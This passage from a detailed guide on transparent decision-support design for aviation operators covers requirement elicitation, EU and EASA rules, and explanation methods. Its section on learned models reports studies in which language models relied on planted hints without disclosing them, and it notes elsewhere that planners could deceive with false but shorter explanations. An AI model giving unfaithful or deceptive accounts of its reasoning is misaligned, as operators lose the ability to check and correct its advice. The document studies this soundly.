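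The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly says in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning that an assessor can measure explainability only after someone has turned it into more specific attributes. The agency proposes understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. These are better than a single adjective, but each still needs a figure or an observable result.

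The fix is to replace the adjective with something a particular operator must be able to find out or do. The example below starts from a remark in MITRE's guide, which develops it only as far as a user story. The later steps are an illustration for the diversion planner, with invented numbers.

1. **Remark.** An Army interviewee asked to be able to "see the assumptions and inputs that went into the automation/algorithm result".
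2. **Code.** The guide files the remark under calibrated trust, in a group about promoting understanding of the automation.
3. **User story.** "As a user, I want access to assumptions and inputs" used in automated analyses and recommendations. The guide's version stops there, without a reason. Another note in the same group supplies one: so that I can check the result myself.
4. **"Shall" statement.** Whenever the planner recommends an airport, it shall let the dispatcher open, in one action, a list of the inputs and assumptions that affected the ranking. The list shall give the value that the planner used for each and mark any value that it assumed because data were missing.
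5. **Pass criterion for the display.** In 50 recorded cases, every value on the list matches the planner's calculation log, and the list omits no input that affected the ranking.
6. **Pass criterion for the operator.** Twenty dispatchers who took no part in the design each handle six diversions. In two of the six, the planner uses a wrong input that contradicts the dispatcher's briefing, such as an open runway that the briefing lists as closed. The dispatchers identify the wrong input within 30 seconds in at least 36 of these 40 cases, and report a non-existent error in no more than 8 of the other 80.

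The reason in the third step determines the test in the last step. If the interviewee had wanted the inputs in order to brief a commander, the test would have to check whether dispatchers could explain the recommendation to someone else.

Both criteria are necessary. A list of 200 accurate values would pass the first and probably fail the second, because nobody could find the wrong runway in half a minute. A short, clear list that did not match the calculation would fail the first but might pass the second if the errors in the test happened to be on it. The limit on false reports is also necessary, because a dispatcher who objected to everything would find every error.

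A rise in the operator's trust would be a poor pass criterion, because a good explanation ought to lower trust when it warns of a malfunction. EASA discusses explanations largely as one way to build trust, although it recognises that an explanation of this kind will not do so.

An operator's remark also does not prove that the feature will help. Dispatchers liked the planner's sliders, but several pilots ignored them. MITRE recommends treating a design concept as a hypothesis about how people will work with the technology, and keeping or rejecting it based on the evidence.

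### Other ways to elicit a mental model

Interviews are good at revealing what operators do and want, but weaker at showing how an operator's ideas fit together or what the operator believes about the machine.

A researcher can ask an operator to draw a concept map to see how the operator's ideas fit together. The operator writes down the things that matter in a diversion and links them with labelled arrows, such as "a wet runway *lengthens* the landing roll". The map may show that pilots see the wind and the runway surface as one problem, while the planner scores them separately. It usually leaves out timing and relative importance, because an arrow looks the same whether the effect takes a minute or an hour. People also vary in how well they draw such maps, and an expert who dislikes drawing may produce a sparse one.

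Card sorting results are easier to compare across people. The researcher writes each factor the planner uses on a card, and each operator sorts the cards into piles and names the piles. The researcher then counts how often people put two cards together. If 9 of 12 pilots put "distance to hospital" with "arrival time", the pair scores 0.75, which is a reason to place the two near each other on the screen. The pile names make useful headings because they are the operators' own. But the sort doesn't show why operators group two factors together, and it can't reveal a factor for which the researcher made no card.

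Neither method tests what operators believe about the system. To test this, the researcher can describe a situation, ask operators which airport the planner will choose, and compare their answers with the planner's choice. If the planner does not exist yet, someone can work out its choice by applying its rules by hand.

Operators can predict a system's answer correctly for the wrong reason. If Cheyenne is both the nearest airport and the safest, a pilot who thinks the planner ranks by distance and one who thinks it ranks by risk will both predict Cheyenne. The researcher needs cases in which these beliefs lead to different predictions, and should ask pilots the reason for each one. Even then, the results apply only to the situations tested. If the results show that a pilot's belief is mistaken, the designer has to decide whether the display should follow that belief or correct it.

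### Disagreement, different roles and tacit knowledge

When experts disagree, it helps to put the same detailed case to each of them. One dispatcher may say that hospital quality matters most in a medical diversion, while another says that speed does. The first may be thinking of a serious injury and the second of a cardiac arrest, in which case both may accept a planner that treats the two conditions differently. If they still disagree about the same patient, the next step is to find out whether they dispute a fact, which someone can look up, or a priority.

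A team should be wary of settling a dispute about priorities by averaging them. If one dispatcher always favours the better hospital and another always favours the nearer airport, a planner that averages their priorities could recommend a middling hospital at a middling distance, which neither would choose. Someone responsible for the outcome, such as the airline's medical adviser, can set the default, and the disagreement is a reason to let operators change it.

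Different roles may need different information about the same situation. A captain with a sick passenger needs to know what to do in the next few minutes, while a dispatcher with 30 aircraft needs to know which of them needs attention. This is why MITRE sets its minimum per role and why a user story begins with a role. An Army interviewee wanted changes of orders to go only to the staff section they affected, not to everyone. Separate displays can cause problems if the captain and the dispatcher discuss a diversion while looking at weather reports of different ages. Each role can have its own summary, but a requirement should ensure that both summaries use the same data.

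Experts are hardest to interview when years of practice have turned deliberate steps into habits and they can't say what they know. A dispatcher, for example, may feel that an airport is a bad choice without being able to say why. The Knowledge Audit approaches this indirectly, by asking what would worry the expert about a newcomer, which brings out skills the expert takes for granted. MITRE also suggests asking people what they would want an intelligent robot to do for them and what they would not want it to do. Qualifications such as "that would be great, as long as..." often contain the requirement.

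When questions don't reveal how an expert makes decisions, the expert's behavior may. A researcher can replay a recording of the expert's work and stop it at each decision. Or the expert can choose between many pairs of invented airports that differ in weather, distance and medical care, and the researcher can use the choices to estimate how much each factor counted. The estimate covers only the factors that the researcher varied. It may also conflict with the expert's account, since people can be sincerely wrong about why they made a decision. The choices are usually the better guide for setting the initial factor weights, while the expert's account is usually better for wording the text on the screen.

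### What European rules require

Requirements come from law as well as from operators. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and two of its articles concern transparency and human oversight.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which for a planner would usually be the airline, not the pilot. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks.

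Article 14 deals more directly with the operator. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include dispatching ambulances, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules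 only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Aviation is regulated separately, but when the European Commission makes detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, "into account". Whether a diversion planner is a safety component may depend on its provider's stated purpose. The European Parliament and Council excluded systems that serve solely for purposes such as "user assistance" or "performance optimisation". A planner intended to reduce the risk of a landing seems to qualify, while one intended only to save fuel might not.

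EASA's 2024 concept paper deals with such tools more directly, grading AI systems by how they share work and authority with people. One example of Level 1B, human assistance, is a cognitive assistant that proposes the best diversion. Existing flight-deck standards are sufficient for simpler aids at Level 1A, but from Level 1B upward the agency wants explanations designed around its five attributes. At Level 2A, where the system carries out part of the work, and Level 2B, where person and machine share strategies and negotiate, it expects designers to weigh the detail of an explanation against the mental effort of understanding it.

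This is guidance, and its successors are still proposals. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They cover assistance and human-AI teaming, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second proposal is to add them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to techniques other than machine learning, including symbolic AI. Covering symbolic AI could matter for planners like NASA's, which rank airports by explicit factors and weights.

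Set against the five requirements for a transparent system, the rules compare as follows:

| Requirement | Article 13 | Article 14 | EASA's 2024 concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the operator's terms, faithful to the calculation | Partly: the deployer can interpret the output | Partly: the overseer can interpret the output | Largely: understandability, relevance and validity |
| Adapts to the person and the moment | No | No, though oversight has to suit the context of use | Partly: timeliness, level of abstraction and a customisable interface |
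| Shows where information comes from and how good it is | Partly: general accuracy and limits, in the instructions | Partly: limits and malfunctions | Partly: records of inputs and outputs for later investigation |
| Operator adds facts, constraints and priorities | No | No: the overseer can only reject, reverse or stop | Foreseen at Level 2B, through shared strategies |
| Operator proposes a solution for evaluation | No | No | Foreseen at Level 2B, through negotiation |

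A planner could therefore satisfy both articles and still give the pilot no way to tell it that a medical crew is waiting in Denver. The aviation guidance goes further, but it provides for a real exchange of ideas only once the machine has become a collaborator. Yet a planner that only gives advice can lack the same fact as one that flies the aircraft.

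## Presenting the system's reasoning in the operator's terms

Designers can use interviews, card sorts and recorded choices to learn which considerations operators weigh. These usually differ from the variables the system uses. NASA's planner had to show information about trauma centres and distances in nautical miles, instead of only a score, before pilots could dispute its reasons. To make this kind of change deliberately, a designer can list the system's variables and the operators', then translate between them.

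### Translating between two lists

1. List every variable that can change the system's output, with its unit. The code or the calculation log is the best source, because design documents may omit details such as the default value for missing data.
2. List the variables that operators use for the same decision. Nordman, Vrotsou and colleagues, for example, had air traffic controllers comment on their own recorded behaviour to identify the cues behind their decisions.
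3. Link each system variable to whatever it corresponds to on the operator's list. Sometimes two numbers on one side make up a single idea on the other.
4. Mark what has no counterpart, on either side.

For the diversion planner, part of the result might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Planner | Pilot | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswind of 14.4 metres per second | Crosswind in knots, compared with the aircraft's limit | "28 knots, limit 33" |
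| Cloud ceiling and visibility, as two numbers | Whether the weather is above the minimums for the approach | "Above minimums", with the margin |
| 34 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt | "I'll probably have to go around" | "Likely to need a second approach" |
| Weighted overall score | No counterpart | A factor-by-factor comparison with the next airport |
| No counterpart | A medical crew is waiting at the gate | "Not considered: medical help at the gate" |

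Converting units is easy, though a number often needs a reference point too. Converting numbers to categories is riskier because a category doesn't show how close a case is to the boundary. If the minimum ceiling is 200 feet, ceilings of 190 and 210 feet get opposite labels in practically the same weather, while 210 and 5,000 feet get the same label. A pilot would want to know that a ceiling is only 10 feet above the minimum, so the display should include the margin.

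The system's reasoning also has to be presented at the right level of abstraction. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) tells designers to combine raw data into summary indicators wherever possible, such as a beamline interlock that reads "open" or "closed". It also requires that operators be able to reach the data behind every summary. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie propose changing the level as the work gets busier. In their example, a software navigator directs a driver to a series of waypoints. It gives the position of each waypoint when there are few, but switches to a map of where they are dense, plus the exact position of the next one, when there are many. They expect this to work only if the driver has practised with both views, and they had not yet tested it.

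The items without a counterpart need the most thought. Pilots don't think in weighted scores, but the score determines the order of the list, so a designer who leaves it out has to make sure the visible rows explain the order. If Denver looks better than Cheyenne on every visible row and still ranks second, the translation has left out something that affected the ranking.

Operators also tend to have an alternative in mind. The pilot wants to know why the planner chose Cheyenne *instead of Denver*, and the answer can leave out everything the two airports have in common. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to produce such answers for systems whose internal workings users cannot read. Users supply the concepts they associate with the task and examples of each, and the software learns to recognise those concepts in the system's internal states. A user can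 then propose an alternative plan and find out what is wrong with it.

Suppose the pilot proposes landing in Denver and the landing fails in the system's simulation. The pilot's concepts include "crosswind within limits", "daylight" and "dry runway", and all three are currently false. The method samples similar situations in which the landing succeeds. Some of these landings are at night and others are on wet runways, so the method rules out daylight and a dry runway as necessary conditions. If the crosswind was within limits in every successful landing, the method reports that as the missing condition.

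If the system has to strike out every concept, it signals that the list is incomplete. This automates the fourth step of the translation and is probably the most valuable part of the method. Without this signal, a system might give the pilot the nearest familiar reason even if it was not the real one. The answers are still estimates, since a concept may survive only because the sample happened to contain no counterexample. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence for each explanation and withhold those that fall below a threshold.

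When the user's alternative would work but cost more, the explanation gives a minimum cost instead. In a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the system planned to jump over a skull, for a total cost of 20. If a user suggested attacking the skull, the system could reply that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500.

### Matching the way the operator already works

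When a system solves a problem the way its operator would, its reasoning needs little translation into the operator's terms. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for the degree to which a machine's apparent problem-solving style matches the operator's. They studied it in air traffic control, where controllers turn aircraft that would otherwise pass too close to each other.

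Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports an experiment with 16 experienced controllers. They first solved a set of conflicts by hand. Later they were given the same conflicts, in a form they did not recognise, with a decision aid that suggested solutions. The aid replayed human solutions rather than computing its own. Half were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict safely in a different way.

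Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. Busy traffic raised acceptance by nearly as much, from 57.0 to 74.6 per cent, perhaps because controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that an operator understood the advice.

More surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own work. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tried to find out why by having 14 Swedish controllers solve one conflict four times. Eleven were consistent in whether they sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one or in front of it, but only three consistently chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right. A replay that copies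 the exact turn may therefore copy a detail the controller never cared about, and a designer who wants to match operators should match them at the level of detail where they are consistent.

The benefit of conformance was also smaller this time. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions of either kind, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

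A larger study produced mixed results. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed data from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden, who received advice based on their own habits, their group's habits or a mathematical optimum. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice in one Italian scenario, but the reverse was true in one Swedish scenario. The personal profiles were based on only six solutions each, and most controllers had varied their solutions. The paper concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which seems too strong given these results.

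Its more useful finding is that controllers responded better to the optimised advice when its target separation between aircraft was about what they would have chosen themselves. Some versions of the display explained the advice and stated this target. This produced no significant overall gain in acceptance, and controllers who preferred a different distance generally liked the advice less the more the display showed them. That is arguably a success for the display, because controllers use separation distance in their own reasoning, and seeing the machine's value for it gave them something specific to disagree with.

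Conformance has several drawbacks. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that imitates a person may reproduce the person's errors. Personal styles can also make handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what both the machine and the last controller were doing. Westin warns that conformance can raise trust regardless of how reliable the system is. The replay experiment could not measure this danger, because every suggestion solved the conflict.

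The team suggests introducing new automation in a highly conformal form and making it less so as trust grows, so that operators can eventually learn better solutions from it. These studies did not test the idea. It is also somewhat uncomfortable, because it uses trust gained by agreeing with operators to support recommendations they would not have chosen.

### Showing the structure of the work

Another approach, ecological interface design, shows the operator the constraints on any solution rather than the machine's reasoning. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente set it out in 1989. As *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) summarises it, the designer analyses the "work domain", meaning the system or environment with its purposes and constraints, and makes those constraints visible.

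The controllers in Westin's experiments used a display of this kind, the solution space diagram. It draws a ring around the selected aircraft and colours the headings that would bring it into conflict with another aircraft. A controller can see at a glance whether the machine's suggestion avoids conflict and which other headings would too. The display works equally well for controllers who prefer left turns and those who prefer right turns, so Westin recommends it as a complement to personalised advice.

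The nine trainees compared two versions of the diagram, one showing conflicts only at the aircraft's current speed and the other at every speed it could fly. They found the fuller version more cluttered, but thought it made the reasons for a suggestion easier to understand. The fuller version did not change how often they accepted suggestions. Westin and colleagues point out that the diagram showed the traffic situation without necessarily explaining why the machine had preferred one solution to another.

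Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, tested the approach outside air traffic. Ninety people recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with an AI that gave its opinion after they had formed their own. Everyone saw charts of the proposed trajectory, but nobody was shown how the AI worked. Some also saw the conditions behind the trajectory: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry.

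People who saw the conditions reached the same initial decision as the AI about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those who didn't. After the AI gave its opinion, agreement averaged around 90 per cent in every group, so people who hadn't seen the conditions changed their minds more often. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. But the AI was always right, so switching to its answer was always correct. The experiment shows that context helped people judge for themselves, but not whether it would have helped them resist bad advice.

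The summary *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* gives second-hand evidence that people were better at detecting and diagnosing faulty advice in complex traffic when Borst and colleagues (2017) added explicit links between the radar screen and the solution space diagram.

The main drawback of this method is that designers have to analyze the work thoroughly and decide which constraints to show. Leaving one out can make sound advice look foolish, as happened when the pilots' tablet map didn't show storms. Geometric constraints are also easy to draw, but it is less obvious how to draw others, such as an airline's reluctance to strand 180 passengers in Cheyenne.

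### Correcting the operator's model

Sometimes the operator's picture of the situation is wrong, and the system's recommendation will look wrong until someone corrects it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as exactly this kind of correction. Their method needs three things: the system's model of the task, the operator's model, and a plan that is the best one in the system's model. An explanation is a set of changes to the operator's model, each of which brings it into line with the system's. The explanation is *complete* if the plan becomes the best one in the operator's revised model as well:

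cost of the plan in the revised model = lowest cost of any plan in the revised model

The method searches for the smallest set of changes that satisfies this condition.

Suppose the pilot and the planner both want to get the sick passenger to treatment as quickly as possible. The pilot expects this to take 35 minutes through Denver and 45 through Cheyenne. The planner has three facts that the pilot lacks:

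- **Storms:** a detour around them adds 15 minutes to the Denver option.
- **Hospital:** a suitable one is closer to Cheyenne's runway than the pilot thinks, which saves 8 minutes.
- **Ambulance:** Cheyenne's has to come from across town, which adds 7 minutes.

| What the pilot learns | Denver (minutes) | Cheyenne (minutes) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 45 | Denver |
| Hospital | 35 | 37 | Denver |
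| Ambulance | 35 | 52 | Denver |
| Hospital and ambulance | 35 | 44 | Denver |
| Storms | 50 | 45 | Cheyenne |
| Storms and ambulance | 50 | 52 | Denver |
| Storms and hospital | 50 | 37 | Cheyenne |
| All three | 50 | 44 | Cheyenne |

The smallest complete explanation mentions only the storms. But if the pilot then hears about the ambulance on the radio, Denver looks two minutes faster and the planner seems to have made a mistake. An explanation that includes both the storms and the hospital would still hold. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation *monotonic*, meaning that no remaining difference between the two models can overturn it. It can be longer, and it usually took more computing to find.

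The smallest explanation can take a long time to compute. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible combinations to consider. In one test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The resulting explanations were often short, however, and in some test domains they contained only about a fifth of the differences.

The group later tried the method on people. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 27 participants played the commander of a rescue robot in a damaged building. They had an outdated map and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one. They could ask for an explanation, in the form of corrections to the map, and those who did mostly reached the right conclusion.

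The experiment also measured how much matching the operator's expectations raised the cost of the robot's routes. The robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that looked best on the commander's outdated map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Even when the route already fitted their map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

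In a companion study, students explained routes to a teammate with a faulty map. They usually corrected every difference, but when the researchers asked them to be brief, most gave the smallest complete explanation. So the method seems closer to how people explain things under pressure than to how they explain them when they have time. Many participants also doubted that corrections alone were enough, and some added notes comparing the route with an alternative.

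The greatest practical difficulty is knowing what the operator believes. The 2017 method assumes that the system has the operator's model, in the same format as its own, and that the operator can work out the best plan from the facts as well as the planner can. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes the first assumption as part of the original approach. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) covers ways to relax it, such as learning from users' feedback which explanations work. But *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) points out that whatever a researcher measures is only a model of the operator's model. If the measured model is wrong, the system may correct a belief the operator never had and leave the real mistake uncorrected.

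People also change more of their beliefs after a correction than the method accounts for. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people everyday rules and facts, then new information that contradicted them and an explanation of the conflict. In 85.5 per cent of the classifiable answers, people changed a general rule or several beliefs, when giving up one specific fact would have been enough. The figure depends partly on counting any change to a rule as a large revision. In a further experiment that counted individual changes, people made an average of 2.14 in the simplest problems, where one would have been enough. A pilot who learns that storms have delayed the Denver approach might similarly conclude that Denver is a bad choice all afternoon. To detect this, a designer has to ask pilots what they now believe, as well as whether they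 accept the recommendation.

### When to fit the operator's model and when to correct it

A display that fits an operator's mistaken mental model can persuade the operator while misstating the system's reasoning. For example, if the planner had recommended an airport for its calm winds, but the display had cited the long runway because pilots like long runways, the pilots would have accepted good advice for a bad reason. The display would also have strengthened the preference that led some of them to crash in the early simulator study.

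The pressure to be brief makes this worse. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) require every correction to agree with the planner's own model, noting that the planner could otherwise deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) discusses how deception might be tempting because an explanation that contradicts the system's own model may be shorter or easier to understand than a true one. A designer who tests explanations only for speed and acceptance could end up favoring false ones.

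A true explanation can mislead too. Suppose the planner gives the shortest explanation, which mentions only the storms, but its information about the Cheyenne hospital is out of date and the nearby hospital can't treat heart patients. The recommendation is then wrong, because the trip through Cheyenne takes 52 minutes, two more than through Denver. The pilot confirms that the storms are real and flies to Cheyenne, because the explanation left out the hospital information that needed checking.

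A simple safeguard is to remove each fact from the planner's model in turn and see whether the recommendation changes. Here, removing either the storms or the hospital changes it, but removing the ambulance does not, so the display should show the storms and the hospital. The test needs only one calculation per fact. It can miss two facts that are each enough to support the recommendation, because removing one leaves the other in place.

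Operators don't need a perfect model of the system. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes how useful models are often simplified and systematically different from the real system. For example, some people press a calculator's "clear" key several times when once would do, and they still get the right sum. An explanation can reasonably use the operator's units, groupings and harmless simplifications. An operator's belief needs correcting when it would lead to a worse decision in a situation they could plausibly meet.

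To find such beliefs, a team can compare the operator's choices with the system's in recorded cases. If the choices always agree, the display can follow the operator's way of thinking. If they disagree and the operator is wrong, the team can check whether the mistake concerns a fact or a rule. The live display should show a missing fact, such as a storm, but training should correct a faulty rule, such as "the longest runway is the safest", because it is hard to unlearn a habit during a diversion. If they disagree and the operator is right, the system's model needs correcting.

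### Fluent explanations from learned models

These safeguards rely on a calculation that someone can compare with the explanation. The diversion planner has one, with named factors and weights. A language model computes its answer from a vast number of learned parameters, few of which correspond to anything a pilot would recognise, and then generates its explanation in the same way. Training favours text that is probable or that people rate highly, and an explanation can be both without mentioning what determined the answer.

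Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes a certain answer. If the model's answer follows the hint, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, acknowledged the hint in less than 20 per cent of the cases where they relied on it. The review also found reasoning models more faithful than other language models, though far from perfect.

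The answer a user sees may also differ from the model's working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The working and the visible answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models, so a designer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the chain of reasoning.

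*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. But models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, and an operator reading the finished text would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Hint experiments test the model, not its readers, so they don't show how often operators are misled. The air traffic trainees felt that they understood the reasons better with the fuller diagram, but their acceptance of advice did not change, which suggests that a feeling of understanding is a poor test of an explanation.

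A better test is to change the factor that the model called decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a version of this test. If a model recommends Cheyenne "because of the storms near Denver", the tester removes the storms from the input and runs the model again. The explanation passes this check if the model now recommends Denver, but if it still recommends Cheyenne, the storms were probably not decisive. The tester needs to repeat this over many cases, because one success could be luck.

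For a structured task such as ranking airports, designers can avoid much of the problem by separating the calculation from the wording. An explicit planner ranks the airports and records which factors changed the order, and a language model only turns that record into sentences. *Lie to Me* notes that a similar approach, which translates the reasoning into symbols, avoids the faithfulness problem in structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended ones. Designers can also use models built on concepts that people can inspect and edit. Even with an explicit planner, someone has to check the sentences against the record, because "storms near Denver" and "storms over Denver" could lead a pilot to different airports.

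## Adapting information to the person and the moment

A faithful explanation in the pilot's own terms can still be too long for the two minutes available, or tell an experienced captain nothing new. Designers can vary four things to fit the display to the person and the moment:

- **Amount of detail:** a single line about the storms near Denver, or the whole table of factors.
- **Format:** text, a map or speech. A pilot looking out of the window can hear a warning but may not read one.
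- **Timing:** at once, after the checklist or after landing.
- **Choice of content:** the approach for a captain, the effect on other flights for a dispatcher, and definitions for a newcomer.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) separate what an adaptive system changes from what triggers the change. The distinction matters because a sensible change can have a poor trigger. For example, shortening messages for an overloaded pilot makes sense, but a system that treats slow replies as a sign of overload may also shorten them for a pilot who is reading carefully.

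For autonomous ships, the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes two triggers for adapting information, the operational risk and the state of the remote operator. Risk is probably the safer trigger to start with, because a system can measure altitude or the distance to a storm but can only estimate whether someone is tired.

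### Who sets the level

The operator adjusts an adaptable display, while an adaptive display adjusts itself. *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2025) notes that an adaptive system may model its user incorrectly and that an adaptable one can overwhelm novices with choices.

An adaptable display is predictable, and operators know things about their own state that no sensor picks up. But changing the settings takes attention, and operators have the least to spare when the setting matters most. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* that operator control may make miscalibrated trust worse. An operator who trusts the system too much has little reason to open the panel that would reveal its mistake. This may be partly why operators who chose their own level in Tatasciore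 and colleagues' experiment did no better than those with a fixed one.

An adaptive display needs no effort from the operator. The evidence for such displays is mostly indirect, from systems that take over tasks or hand them back. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined studies of these systems and found reliably lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust developed better when people could see the changes and quickly override them.

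Users tend to want some automatic adaptation and some control over it. Learners in the workshops behind *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) wanted guidance to adapt to their expertise automatically, but also wanted to control how it did so. In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026), 25 people reviewed three prototypes. Eleven preferred the one in which the system suggested changes and the user accepted or rejected them, eight preferred automatic changes and six preferred full control, though chance could easily produce that split.

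The diversion planner could reasonably set its default level of detail by phase of flight. The pilot could bring back the full table with one press, and it would stay open until the pilot closed it.

### The cost of reading

Reading an explanation takes some of the attention that the system was meant to save. NASA's dispatchers took 37 seconds longer per flight plan change with the richer display. Barber and colleagues add that busy operators have little capacity left to learn from what they read, so they may need the same explanation just as much next time.

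However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies transparency shortened decision times or left them unchanged. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed.

Both results can be true if a display's effect on speed depends on whether it replaces a search or adds one. Showing the crosswind next to the runway saves the pilot from looking it up, whereas a list of 40 inputs takes extra time to read. Operators can also be faster because they agree with the system too readily. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency usually helps people use automation more accurately but can also bias them towards accepting its advice.

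### Explaining before and after the task

Barber and colleagues applied Miller's idea of explaining before and after the task to an Air Force system that defends against small drones. The system ranks possible responses by weighted scores, much as the diversion planner ranks airports, and can act on its own under some conditions. Operators who don't know those conditions may find its actions confusing, so it is better to explain them in a briefing beforehand than during an attack.

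| Phase | Drone defence | Diversion planner (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The system's purpose and design | How factor weights produce a ranking |
| Briefing | How the system will approach the task in today's conditions | Which airports on tonight's route have doubtful forecasts |
| Task | Which responses the rules now allow | "Storms near Denver" |
| Debriefing | What the system did at each point in the mission | A replay of why Cheyenne ranked first |

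Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less information during the task as their mental models improve, until they need only critical clarifications. That is plausible for someone who uses the system every day, but an airline pilot may go months between diversions and forget much of the training.

A briefing also can't cover what nobody foresaw, such as a passenger's chest pains, and a debriefing comes too late to help that passenger, so some information has to be given during the task. Barber and colleagues proposed an experiment with six groups: one with transparency in every phase, one with none, and four that each lacked it in one phase. They realised they could not remove it completely from the task, because operators need to know the system's status and progress to do their job. They reported no results and knew of no earlier study that had tested transparency outside the task,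 so Miller's idea is based more on reasoning than on evidence.

### A controller that estimates trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that decides how much information to show before each decision. In each mission, online participants searched 15 simulated buildings for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time. They chose heavy or light armour for each building. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light, but participants in light armour lost another 20 seconds to an injury if gunmen were present.

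At low transparency, the robot recommended an armour and reported whether it had detected gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors registered, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The controller can't observe the operator's trust or workload directly, so it estimates them from behaviour, using a model called a partially observable Markov decision process.

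| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | Whether the person followed the advice, and how long they took to decide |
| Inputs | The recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the level of transparency |
| Reward | Penalties for time lost through the choice of armour and for time spent deciding |

For each building, the controller predicts how the person's state has changed, chooses the transparency with the highest expected reward, and then corrects its estimate based on what the person does.

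The correction can be drastic. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the advice 97.9 per cent of the time and people with low trust reject it 99.7 per cent of the time. The initial probability of high trust is 87.1 per cent. If someone rejects the first recommendation, then, leaving out the prediction step, the probability of high trust becomes

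0.871 × 0.0213 ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.9971) = 0.13

A single rejection lowers the estimate from 87 to 13 per cent, so "trust" in this model means little more than agreeing with the planner. A pilot who rejected Cheyenne because a medical crew was waiting in Denver would look just like one who distrusted the planner.

The reward combines the two penalties:

total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

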